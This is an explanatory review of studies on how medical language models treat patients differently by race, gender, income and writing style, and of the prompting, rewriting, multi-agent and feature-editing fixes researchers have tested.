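A language model learns to predict the next word, so it learns which words tend to appear together. Suppose 1,000 passages about sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, include the patient's race, and 700 of them describe the patient as Black. A model that predicts this text well will make about 70% of the sarcoidosis patients it invents Black, whatever the share among real patients. The two shares can differ widely because writers mention race selectively, for instance only when a patient belongs to the group at highest risk.

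In *Cross-Care* (2024), Shan Chen, Jack Gallifant and colleagues counted how often disease names appeared near words for race and gender in the Pile, a public collection of training text. They compared these counts with language models' associations between diseases and demographic groups, and with real disease rates in the United States. The models' associations differed substantially from the real rates. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) made a similar comparison for GPT-4, but used public text as a substitute for the model's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

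*Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* explains that staff can also copy stigmatising phrases such as "poor historian" from one clinical note into the next, so one doctor's irritation may appear in several training examples. Mistaken beliefs can enter the notes too. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an experiment in which half of a sample of White medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Participants with these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower.

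A model's behaviour is hard to predict from its training text alone. Maslenkova and colleagues trained models on mostly scientific text. These models wrote neutrally about ethnic groups, but they overprescribed opioids to Native American and Middle Eastern patients and underprescribed them to older people. Models trained on general web text showed different patterns.

Developers then train models on human preferences, which may teach a model to be careful when a prompt says "a Black woman". The same model may be less careful when only a name, an address or a dialect suggests the patient's race. Young and Matthews cite a 2024 study in which models made racist decisions about people based on their dialect alone. Tonneau and colleagues (2026) tested models with 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped. A model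 could therefore pass a test that states a patient's group and fail one that uses names instead.

### Stereotyped patients

The first tests of commercial models found crude errors. In 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked four models nine questions about supposed racial differences in the body, five times each. Every model repeated some debunked claims, and answers to the same question varied. In 2024, Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent patients with various diseases, and the patients it described fit stereotypes.

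*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the second experiment with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before answering. Newer models have since replaced both. The team ran each combination of 18 conditions and ten request wordings 100 times per model, producing 36,000 invented patients. They counted a condition as misrepresented if a group's share differed from its real US share by more than 20 percentage points.

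| Model | Conditions misrepresented by race | Conditions misrepresented by gender | Median excess of Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024 study) | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 points |

Reasoning did not remove the stereotypes. In 20 sampled cases, DeepSeek-R1 justified its choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in" but gave no figures. Docking and colleagues suspect that justifying the choice may even strengthen the stereotype. The GPT-4 figures come from an earlier study with somewhat different prompts, so the apparent increase in stereotyping is less certain than the lack of improvement.

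A model may also be producing a typical patient rather than a random one. If 60% of people with a disease are women, a woman is the best single example, but a model that produces the best example every time will produce only women. This could explain why both models exaggerated whichever gender was more common. It does not explain why they generated too many Black patients with high blood pressure, since most Americans with that condition are not Black.

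The skew matters most directly for teaching, because students who practise on these cases may learn the wrong picture of a disease. It could also affect diagnosis. Docking and colleagues give the example of a model that makes 60% of its HIV patients Black when the real share is 40%:

real odds that a patient with HIV is Black = 40 / 60 = 0.67

model's odds = 60 / 40 = 1.5

If the model used the same association to diagnose people, it would overstate a Black patient's odds of HIV, relative to everyone else's, by a factor of 2.25 (1.5 / 0.67). It might also be slower to suspect HIV in a White patient. But this experiment tested only how the model invents patients, which is a different task from diagnosing them.

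### One emergency with many identities

According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), Omar and colleagues tested the medical decisions of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the main differences remained after the team corrected for the number of comparisons.

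An earlier version of the study gives more detail. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, used 500 cases that another language model had written, 200 of which two doctors checked. Each case appeared once without an identity, as a control, and once with each of 23 labels, such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". The models answered four questions about each version. For every question, the team calculated a bias score:

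bias score = average over groups of | group's mean answer − control's mean answer |

Answers run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most urgent or intensive option, and the team expressed the scores as percentages.

| Question | Lowest score among nine models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| How urgent is the case? | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Which tests does the patient need? | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Home, observation, ward or intensive care? | 1.0% | 2.4% |
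| Does the patient need a mental health assessment? | 2.2% | 25.0% |

The mental health question produced by far the largest differences. The models recommended a mental health assessment about 41% more often for unhoused patients, and about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual patients or the control. Race had only a small effect on urgency. The models rated Black patients' cases as slightly more urgent than the control's, by less than two percentage points, which does not fit the usual pattern of neglect.

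In one case, a 45-year-old had hurt their back lifting a heavy box. Most of the models did not recommend a mental health assessment in the control version, but did when the patient was labeled "bisexual" or "transgender woman". They also recommended one when the label was "heterosexual", as they did in three of the other four cases that Omar and colleagues describe. Part of the effect may therefore come from mentioning sexuality at all, which is unusual in a note about back pain, but that would not explain the difference between LGBTQIA+ and heterosexual patients.

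### The same care record for a man and a woman

Many care services use language models for paperwork, where a model can affect treatment without recommending any. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used Llama 3, a Meta model, to change the gender in social workers' descriptions of older people in London, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". He left out records that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised the 617 pairs of original and altered records at six lengths.

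Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference by gender in tone, topics or choice of words. Summaries from Google's Gemma included more about physical and mental health when the person was a man, and described his conditions more directly. They more often played down a woman's needs. Councils allocate care by need, so a social worker who read only the summary might offer a woman less help than a man with the same record. Rickman did not test whether social workers would do so. He used small versions of both models, which date from 2024.

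The tools that measure bias can be biased too. Rickman planned to use three programs that score the tone of a text, but one of them gave different scores to the original records when only the gender changed. He dropped it because it would have shown a gender difference even in summaries that treated men and women the same.

### The noise floor

Omar and colleagues did not measure how much the models' answers varied between runs. This variation is the noise floor of an identity-swap test:

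noise floor = pairs of answers to an identical prompt that differ / all such pairs

Young and Matthews describe measurements by Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), who found noise floors from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. In one model, the floor was 2.2% for decisions about moving patients to intensive care and 17.9% for caution over controlled drugs, which include opioids. If a model changes its opioid decision in 15% of cases when the patient's race changes, it might have changed that many anyway.

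Noise also inflates the bias score, because the formula ignores the direction of each difference, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose an unbiased model changes 10% of its yes-or-no answers when asked again. Over 500 cases, its expected bias score is:

0.8 × √(0.10 / 500) = 1.1%

With noise floors of 2.5% to 23.7%, noise alone would be expected to produce scores of 0.6% to 1.7%. Seven of the nine models scored 1.4% or less on urgency, so noise could explain most of the urgency scores, but it could not explain the 25% score on the mental health question. Omar and colleagues' significance tests allow for chance, so noise is a reason to distrust the small scores in the table but not the differences that passed those tests.

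The opposite mistake is to assume that a model is fair because a new identity changes its answers no more often than a rerun does. Suppose a model offers an opioid with probability *p* to patients from group A and *q* to patients from group B, all with the same injury. Comparing answers across the groups raises the share that differ, relative to the average noise floor of the two groups, by only:

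(*p* − *q*)²

If the model offers the drug to 50% of group A and 30% of group B, the average noise floor is 46%, and 50% of answers differ between the groups. A large bias of 20 percentage points therefore puts disagreement only four points above the noise floor. Researchers also need to compare the average treatment each group receives, which would show the full 20-point difference.

### Pain treatment across 17 models

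Young and Matthews studied pain because doctors have no objective test for it and treat it unequally. In one emergency department, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid.

Their first experiment used six cases, such as a broken thigh and a kidney stone, and four small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Each patient was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name, such as Greg Baker or Lakisha Washington. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. The table shows how often the decision to give a strong opioid differed when the prompt stated race and sex.

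| Model | Same patient, asked twice | White man compared with another patient |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 4.5% |

Changing the patient's identity made little more difference than asking again. No average difference in pain ratings or opioids remained significant after correction.

The second experiment tested 17 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Some ran with more than one setting, such as reasoning on and off, which made 24 configurations. Most configurations also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between a White man and another patient, and no difference remained statistically significant after they corrected for all the comparisons. When they corrected within each model separately,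 six differences remained significant, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest difference in opioid offers was for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, which offered an opioid to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

The result is much more certain for pain ratings than for opioids. On the Q-Pain cases, Young and Matthews could rule out differences in ratings of more than about a quarter of a point. For opioid offers and high doses, they could rule out only differences larger than about 16 percentage points, or about 20 in the first experiment. They could therefore have missed a gap in some models as large as the 11-point one between women and men in the emergency department.

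The Q-Pain cases also make undertreatment unlikely. The clinician's reference answer in all 50 cases is to offer a low dose of an opioid, and nine of the 17 configurations that answered them offered one to at least 95% of White men. The study cannot show whether a model would wrongly refuse an opioid to some groups in less clear-cut cases. Young and Matthews wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first results and call the analysis exploratory.

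Two details of the study show how easily a test for bias can mislead. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of answers. That version would have found no bias in the ratings because the models were not assessing pain. In the main experiment, Gemma 3 rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men, but nearly all of this difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The other, Todd Walsh, got ratings like everyone else's, so a test with one name per group could have reported a bias against White men.

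The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same White men, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. Gemma 3 recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when run through an online service than when a compressed copy of the same weights was run on a local computer. A hospital therefore needs to test the exact version it will use.

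### Triage judged by what happened next

An identity-swap test can show that two answers differ, but not which one is wrong. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study that could tell, because it used patients whose later condition was known. Philip Jarrett and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine*. Their method had four steps:

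1. They took emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later got much worse.
2. They asked three open models which patient should come first. With neutral clinical information, all three chose the patient who would deteriorate well above half the time.
3. They added one detail to that patient's record, such as a psychiatric history, and asked again.
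4. They counted how often the detail made the model switch to the other patient.

Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that the team made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused a harmful switch in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies caused one in up to 9.5%. Young and Matthews add that homelessness, substance use and age also caused harmful switches. Race, language and insurance did not consistently cause them.

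Some of these switches could be noise, since a rerun alone can turn a right answer into a wrong one. But noise should have caused as many switches for race and insurance as for psychiatric history. The team also described the same kind of fact in two ways, for example as "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" or "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The more stigmatising version raised the rate of harmful switches by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the two drug descriptions differ medically, because someone who used heroin today faces different risks from someone in treatment.

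A model that ignores race can still harm one racial group more than another if details that mislead the model, such as "frequent visitor", appear more often in that group's records. Suppose this phrase appears in the records of 10% of group A and 20% of group B, and the model wrongly moves 9% of those patients down the queue because of it. The model would then delay 0.9% of group A and 1.8% of group B. An identity-swap test that changed only the patient's race would miss this difference, because "frequent visitor" would stay in the record.

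### When a different answer is medically right

A patient's group can be medically relevant, as sex is to breast cancer. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) tested a case where this matters, a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. Wong changed only the stated age and gender, and ran each version 30 times on three models. The table shows how often each model sent young patients to an emergency department.

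| Model | Young women | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The difference disappeared in all three models when the patients were 65. The models had diagnosed most of the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain that mainly affects women of childbearing age. They kept a tumour among the possible causes for men. They rated the symptoms about equally severe in both sexes.

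The models were right to consider that diagnosis more likely in young women. It does not follow that those women could safely wait. Emergency care is worthwhile if:

chance of a dangerous cause × harm from delay > cost of the visit

Suppose the visit is worthwhile whenever the chance of a dangerous cause is above 2%, and this chance is 4% for a young woman and 8% for a young man. The man is at greater risk, but both should go. If the threshold were 5%, it would be correct to advise only the man to go. Wong argues that models should judge urgency separately from the most likely diagnosis. This seems right for these symptoms, because the condition the models chose can also permanently damage a patient's sight. The study used only one set of symptoms, so it does not show how often models make this mistake with other illnesses.

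By the same reasoning, the higher admission rate that Omar and colleagues found for unhoused patients is not clearly an error, because a doctor may have good reason to admit someone with pneumonia who has nowhere to recover. But a patient's income does not change whether a scan would help. GPT-4o's answers often cited the higher rate of depression among LGBTQIA+ people as the reason for recommending a mental health assessment. But when two doctors reviewed cases in which most of the models had changed their answer, they found no clinical reason for an assessment.

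### Why the results differ

The studies by Omar's team and by Young and Matthews conflict less than they seem to. Omar's team found the largest effects for housing, sexual orientation and gender identity, which Young and Matthews did not test. The effects of race on urgency in Omar's study were under two percentage points, and Young and Matthews could have missed much larger differences than that in opioid decisions. Wong's result is also compatible with Young and Matthews's, because each of their cases had one fixed age, so they could not have found a gap that affects young women but not older ones.

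A patient's identity seems to affect a model's answer most when the case itself leaves the answer open. A request to invent a patient contains no clinical facts about that patient, so the model can draw only on its associations, and the patients it invents are strongly stereotyped. A note about back pain contains little information about mental health, and identity labels often changed the answers to mental health questions. In Young and Matthews' first experiment, the medical details explained 86% to 100% of the variation in pain ratings, so race and sex could explain little of it.

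Older models also did worse on some of these tasks. The 2021 study that introduced Q-Pain found differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3. A later study by Cameron Young and colleagues gave 40 real cases to GPT-4 and Gemini and found that neither race nor sex influenced the models' pain ratings or opioid choices. But the tests with invented patients show that newer models are not better at everything. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. Young and Matthews found no reliable difference of that kind in the Qwen models they tested. The two studies used different prompts and model versions, so each result could be correct for its own task.

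The way a question is posed can affect a language model's answer as much as the patient's identity does. Young and Matthews cite an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only by name. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance remained significant after correction. Asking the model to rank the applications instead of rating them had effects about as large as the differences between groups.

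In a study with 432,000 answers, a difference of one or two percentage points can be statistically significant even if it changes few decisions. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, calls bias in these models pervasive. To tell whether a newer null result contradicts that, readers need to know how large each difference was and how large a difference the newer study could have missed.

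### What would show harm in a clinic

A biased answer harms a patient only if someone acts on it, and none of these experiments followed patients whose care a model had influenced. A nurse might ignore the advice to send a young woman home, or trust it because it sounds confident. Mount Sinai's researchers plan to pilot models in hospitals, which could begin to show whether biased answers affect patients' care.

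A hospital could first run the model on current patients' full notes, without showing staff its advice, and compare that advice with what later happened to patients in each group. The notes would include indirect cues to identity that short test cases leave out. If the model did well, the hospital could randomly assign some shifts to use it and others to work as usual, then compare how long seriously ill patients in each group waited and how many deteriorated.

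Models need to be compared with usual care because human triage is also unequal. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff misjudged the urgency of about a third of the most serious cases. Black men were 41% more likely than White women to be given too low a priority. A biased model could therefore still improve care if its gap were smaller than the one among staff. Passing every identity-swap test is not enough, since a model could do so and still make care worse if it missed serious illness more often than staff do, across all groups.

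Such a trial would have to be large. If staff misjudge a third of serious cases, detecting a change of five percentage points within one group takes about 1,400 seriously ill patients from that group on shifts with the model and the same number on shifts without it. Detecting a change of two points takes almost 9,000 for each set of shifts. One hospital could not recruit that many unhoused or transgender patients in a reasonable time, so several would have to pool their results.

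## Whether instructions can remove a language model's bias

A hospital that cannot run such a trial or retrain a model it rents from a technology company can still change how it uses the model. The hospital can tell the model to ignore a patient's background, have it rewrite the patient's words before answering, or delete the patient's race from the case. These fixes are cheap, need no training data labeled by group, and can be used even when the model runs on another company's servers. Researchers have also tried editing a model's internal features while it runs, which avoids retraining but requires access to the model's weights.

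### Typos, capitals and colourful language

Patients who never state their race or income still differ in how they write. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether these differences affect the medical advice that language models give. They changed 61 messages from fictional cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, each in nine ways that kept the medical facts the same. Four models from 2024 or earlier (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med) then answered every version three times.

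The table shows six of the nine changes. The figures are percentage points above the noise floor, which the team measured by rerunning the original messages.

| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
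| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The right-hand column includes only changes towards less care. Overall accuracy on these questions did not fall, so other errors must have become rarer. The study shows that the advice was unstable, but it is weaker evidence that untidy writing makes advice worse overall. It also used a small Llama model to write four of the nine kinds of change and to classify all the answers, though the team checked samples of the model's work by hand.

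When Gourabathina and colleagues added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men, although the spaces carry no information about gender. The researchers also deleted every sign of gender and asked the models to guess each patient's gender from the remaining text. The advice still differed between patients the models guessed were women and those they guessed were men. Some of that difference could be legitimate, since the two groups may have had different complaints.

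### The same case in three voices

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) used a language model to rewrite the whole account in 1,000 multiple-choice cases written for US medical licensing exams. The model retold each case in three voices. The clinical voice is a doctor's summary. In the socioeconomic voice, the patient talks about money and work. In the cultural voice, the patient talks about family and tradition and describes symptoms in metaphors. A language model then checked the retellings and confirmed that every original fact was still there, and three physicians who read 300 of them found nothing missing or altered.

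Twelve open models, all small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, then answered the questions. Two were medical models. On average, the models got 63.5% right in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. With the two patient voices pooled, accuracy was 9.6 percentage points lower than in the clinical voice (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0), which meant 26% more wrong answers. All 12 models did worse in both patient voices, and the larger models lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

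One case describes a 53-year-old shopkeeper who has grown irritable and forgetful, cannot find words and has accused a customer of witchcraft. He has Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia. In the clinical version, he denies hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose the right answer. In the cultural voice, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

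Singh and colleagues think the models read the metaphor as a symptom, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The models made the same mistake in the socioeconomic voice, where the man says plainly that he isn't seeing things. That version also ended with the complete original case, which the retelling model had accidentally left in.

Singh and colleagues do not claim that the voice alone causes the loss. The patients' accounts were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, about half gave no age in figures, and most added some medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. The retelling model also ran at a setting that made its writing more random for the patient voices. The team checked what it could:

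- Length and added detail made no measurable difference.
- A missing age explained a small part of the loss.
- In 84 socioeconomic accounts that contained the whole original case, accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than in the clinical voice.
- In the 106 questions where both patient accounts gave an age and added almost nothing, the loss was 6.5 points.

The effect therefore seems real for these texts, but they contain phrases few patients would use, such as words hiding "like shy birds in a thicket". The loss could be smaller for real patients, or larger for those whose accounts leave out facts that these retellings kept.

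### Ignoring the voice or rewriting it

The simplest remedy was an instruction to ignore how the patient describes the symptoms and focus on the clinical facts. Singh and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step, and tried both together. They then tested rewriting, which takes two steps:

1. The model turns the patient's account into a short clinical note. It must keep every symptom, number and medicine, drop money worries, emotions and metaphors, and add nothing.
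2. The same model answers the exam question from the note, without seeing the patient's own words.

A variant replaced the note with a form that had fixed fields, such as symptoms and test results. The table leaves out OpenBioLLM, a medical model that could not reliably write the notes.

| Method | Correct, clinical voice | Correct, patient voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 points |
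| Instruction to ignore the voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 points |
| Instruction and reasoning | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 points |
| Fixed form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 points |
| Rewriting as a note | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 points |

The instruction removed 14% of the gap, but only because accuracy fell in the clinical voice while hardly changing in the patient voices. The fixed form made results worse in every voice. Rewriting halved the gap, raising accuracy by 3.9 points in the patient voices and lowering it by 1.2 points in the clinical voice. In the shopkeeper's case, the number of models that answered correctly rose with rewriting from 2 to 8 in the cultural voice and from 2 to 5 in the socioeconomic voice.

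Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in the patient voices as much as rewriting did, and it also helped in the clinical voice. Singh and colleagues conclude that prompting barely helps, but that is true only of the gap between the patient and clinical voices. Under the max-min standard the two methods are practically tied, and a hospital that cares more about correct diagnoses than about closing the gap would choose step-by-step reasoning. Nobody has yet tested the two methods together, which might combine their benefits.

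Rewriting also introduces errors. Of the notes based on patient voices, 34% gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, and it was typically about eight years off. Of the notes from the socioeconomic voice, 29% included a vital sign, test result or dose that was not in the account, as did 19% of those from the cultural voice. A doctor who saw only the note could mistake an invented blood pressure for a measurement, so the patient's own words need to stay in the record.

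### When an instruction works

A small experiment with stronger models had more encouraging results. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) wrote two epilepsy cases, one about diagnosis and one about treatment, each in two versions with the same medical facts. In the diagnosis case, the patient was either a male banker from Texas or an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes. Six leading models of late 2025 answered each version ten times, with and without a request to consider what the answer would be without the irrelevant facts.

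| Question | Wealthy patient, before → after | Poor patient, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 58% → 68% correct | 13% → 42% correct | 45 → 27 points |
| Treatment | 63% → 67% correct | 38% → 58% correct | 25 → 8 points |

On average, the instruction made diagnoses of both patients more accurate, with a larger improvement for the poorer one. But the effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses of the poor patient went from 0% to 100% correct, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from 30% to 0%. The experiment used only two cases, so the averages are weak evidence of how the instruction would work on other illnesses. The patients also differed in sex, origin, income and cleanliness, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences affected the diagnoses.

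Singh and colleagues' result may differ because their models were much smaller. The difference may also come from what the model has to ignore. A model can set aside "undocumented" as a separate fact, but a patient's voice is also its only source for the symptoms. The instruction in the epilepsy study also asked the model to imagine the case without the irrelevant facts, which is closer to rewriting the case than to ignoring those facts.

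### Teams of models

Some developers link several copies of a model into a team that discusses a case before deciding, in the hope that the copies will correct one another. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether such a team also corrects bias. They used 120 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital and changed one word, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". Each team had five copies of one model and worked in three stages:

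1. Each member chose a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, along with other decisions such as tests and admission.
2. The members read some of their colleagues' decisions and revised their own, twice.
3. A further call to the model combined the five decisions into one.

The teams used five open models, from Qwen, Mistral, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The researchers linked the members in four ways: each member read all the others, each read its two neighbours in a ring, each read only the one before it in a chain, or all communication went through a central member.

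In all 20 combinations of model and team structure, the Black version received more urgent triage on average. Each combination ran three times, and the gap went the same way in 57 of the 60 runs and was zero in the other three. Random variation would have produced gaps in both directions about equally often, so the race word almost certainly had an effect. However, all 20 combinations used the same 120 cases, so their results are not independent.

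The gaps were small, from 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level. The largest is the same as moving about 7 in every 100 Black patients up one level. By comparison, the teams' decisions differed from the urgency levels in the hospital's records by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average.

The models also gave more urgent ratings to the group that many people expect them to neglect. Omar and colleagues found a slight effect of race on urgency in the same direction. Wang and colleagues count this as a harm because care should not depend on a label, and because extra urgency for one group uses up staff time that others need. The test cannot show which version received the better decision. The models mostly rated patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so the more urgent rating was often closer to the hospital's.

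Discussion can hide a racial gap, as it did in the case of a man who had a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five team members chose level 3 when the man was White. When he was Black, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after reading the others' decisions. Both teams ended in full agreement, so someone who read only one of the discussions would not have seen that their answers differed by a level.

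### Repairs that come too late

Wang and colleagues tried four ways to remove the bias. In three of them, they told the model that made the final decision to ignore race, removed the race word from the text that model read, or warned every team member about stereotypes. In the fourth, they gave each of the five members a different version of the same patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or no race stated. The table covers teams in which every member read what all the others wrote. The figures show how much more urgent, in triage levels, the teams rated the Black version.

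| Model | No repair | Instruction at the end | Race removed at the end | Warning to every member | Different versions* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Mistral | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.050 | −0.006 |
| MedGemma | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| Phi-4 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.078 | 0.008 |
| Llama | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.075 | 0.003 |

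*The difference within one team, between the member that saw the Black version and the member that saw the White one.

The two repairs at the end failed because the members' triage levels already reflected the patient's race, and removing the word from the final text could not change those levels. The warning widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations and raised the average gap across all 20 from 0.044 to 0.071. This may be because a warning about racial stereotypes draws attention to race and leads the model to overcompensate, but the experiment did not test this.

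Giving the members different versions reduced the gap by 67 to 94%, but this figure compares the gap between two ordinary teams' decisions with the disagreement inside a single mixed team. A mixed team makes only one decision per patient, whatever the patient's race, so its decisions cannot differ by race in this test. The figure therefore measures how far the members came to agree with one another. It also applies only to teams in which every member read all the others. In the chain, where the five views were never brought together, disagreement grew in three of the five models.

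Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler fix, removing the race word before any member read the case, and it worked just as well. The gap was necessarily zero, and accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that the mixed team might be more useful when a record hints at race in ways that are hard to delete, but they did not test this. Someone would also have to write convincing versions of those hints for every group.

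### Editing the model's internal features

If a model's internal numbers encode information about race from the start, another option is to remove that information inside the model. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, tried this on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. One feature responded to "African American" in hospital notes, but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

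To test whether this feature affected the models' answers, the researchers strengthened it while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients the models judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening the matching feature for white patients changed the share by less than 10 points.

Switching the feature off helped with a simple task. When the smaller model generated fictional patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered that share to 64%, and switching the feature off lowered it to 46%.

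Ahsan and Wallace gave the models realistic tasks, using hospital notes and pain cases that differed only in the patient's stated race, and compared how strongly the models favoured "yes" over "no". Switching off all the race features the researchers had found made no difference in three of five tests and very little in the other two. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap between races in four of the tests. In the fifth, about cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected and made the model lean towards "yes" for white patients.

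The original differences were small, mostly equivalent to raising a 50% chance of "yes" to about 55%, so even a successful correction would have changed few answers. Still, the comparison is fairly strong evidence against this kind of editing, because the simpler method did better on the same cases.

A likely reason is that a model stores information about race in several places. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that changing a single layer of a model was enough to change a patient's gender in the text it wrote, while information about race was spread over several layers and words. As with X-ray models, removing all the information about race may also remove useful medical information.

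Models that describe scenes to people with impaired vision may fail to recognise a woman as the doctor in the room. *DSO* (2025) reports that existing editing methods do not correct this bias well, and uses reinforcement learning to find edits that reduce it directly.

### Correcting only some answers

*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) adjusts the final answer instead of the features. The main test asked a small Llama model whether hospital records showed each of 16 diseases. Changing one gender word changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, although gender was irrelevant to all 16 diseases.

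Their method tracks how the model's preference for "yes" or "no" changes from layer to layer. If an early preference grows much stronger, the method reinforces it. If an early "yes" hardly strengthens, the method pushes the answer towards "no". It doesn't adjust other answers, including those where early and late layers favour different answers.

This corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. The share of answers that depended on the gender word fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for high blood pressure and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes. The method changes real answers and works without anyone having to identify which detail is misleading the model, but it left much of the dependence on gender in place. Sakib and colleagues did not test race.

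Instructions did worse in the same test. Telling the model to rely only on clinical findings corrected 12.9% of the wrong answers but made 2.8% of the right ones wrong. Because most answers were right to begin with, the result was a net loss of 126 right answers. Step-by-step reasoning made almost half the right answers wrong, although it had helped in Singh and colleagues' test. Part of the decline may come from the scoring, which counted a response without a clear answer as wrong.

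### Different wording, same answer

An instruction can change what a model writes without making its decisions fairer. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) added one sentence about equity to medical exam questions and gave the questions to 47 models. The share of responses that mentioned a race, income level or other characteristic missing from the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. An equally long sentence about avoiding diagnostic errors had far less effect.

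Most of these additions were general remarks, such as how common a disease is in a certain group, and did not affect the answer. According to a language model that checked the responses, the added detail changed the answer in 2.4% of them, nearly always to a wrong one. Overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%, so the net harm was probably smaller than the 2.4% figure suggests. The sentence made the responses sound more attentive to equity but also made them slightly less accurate.

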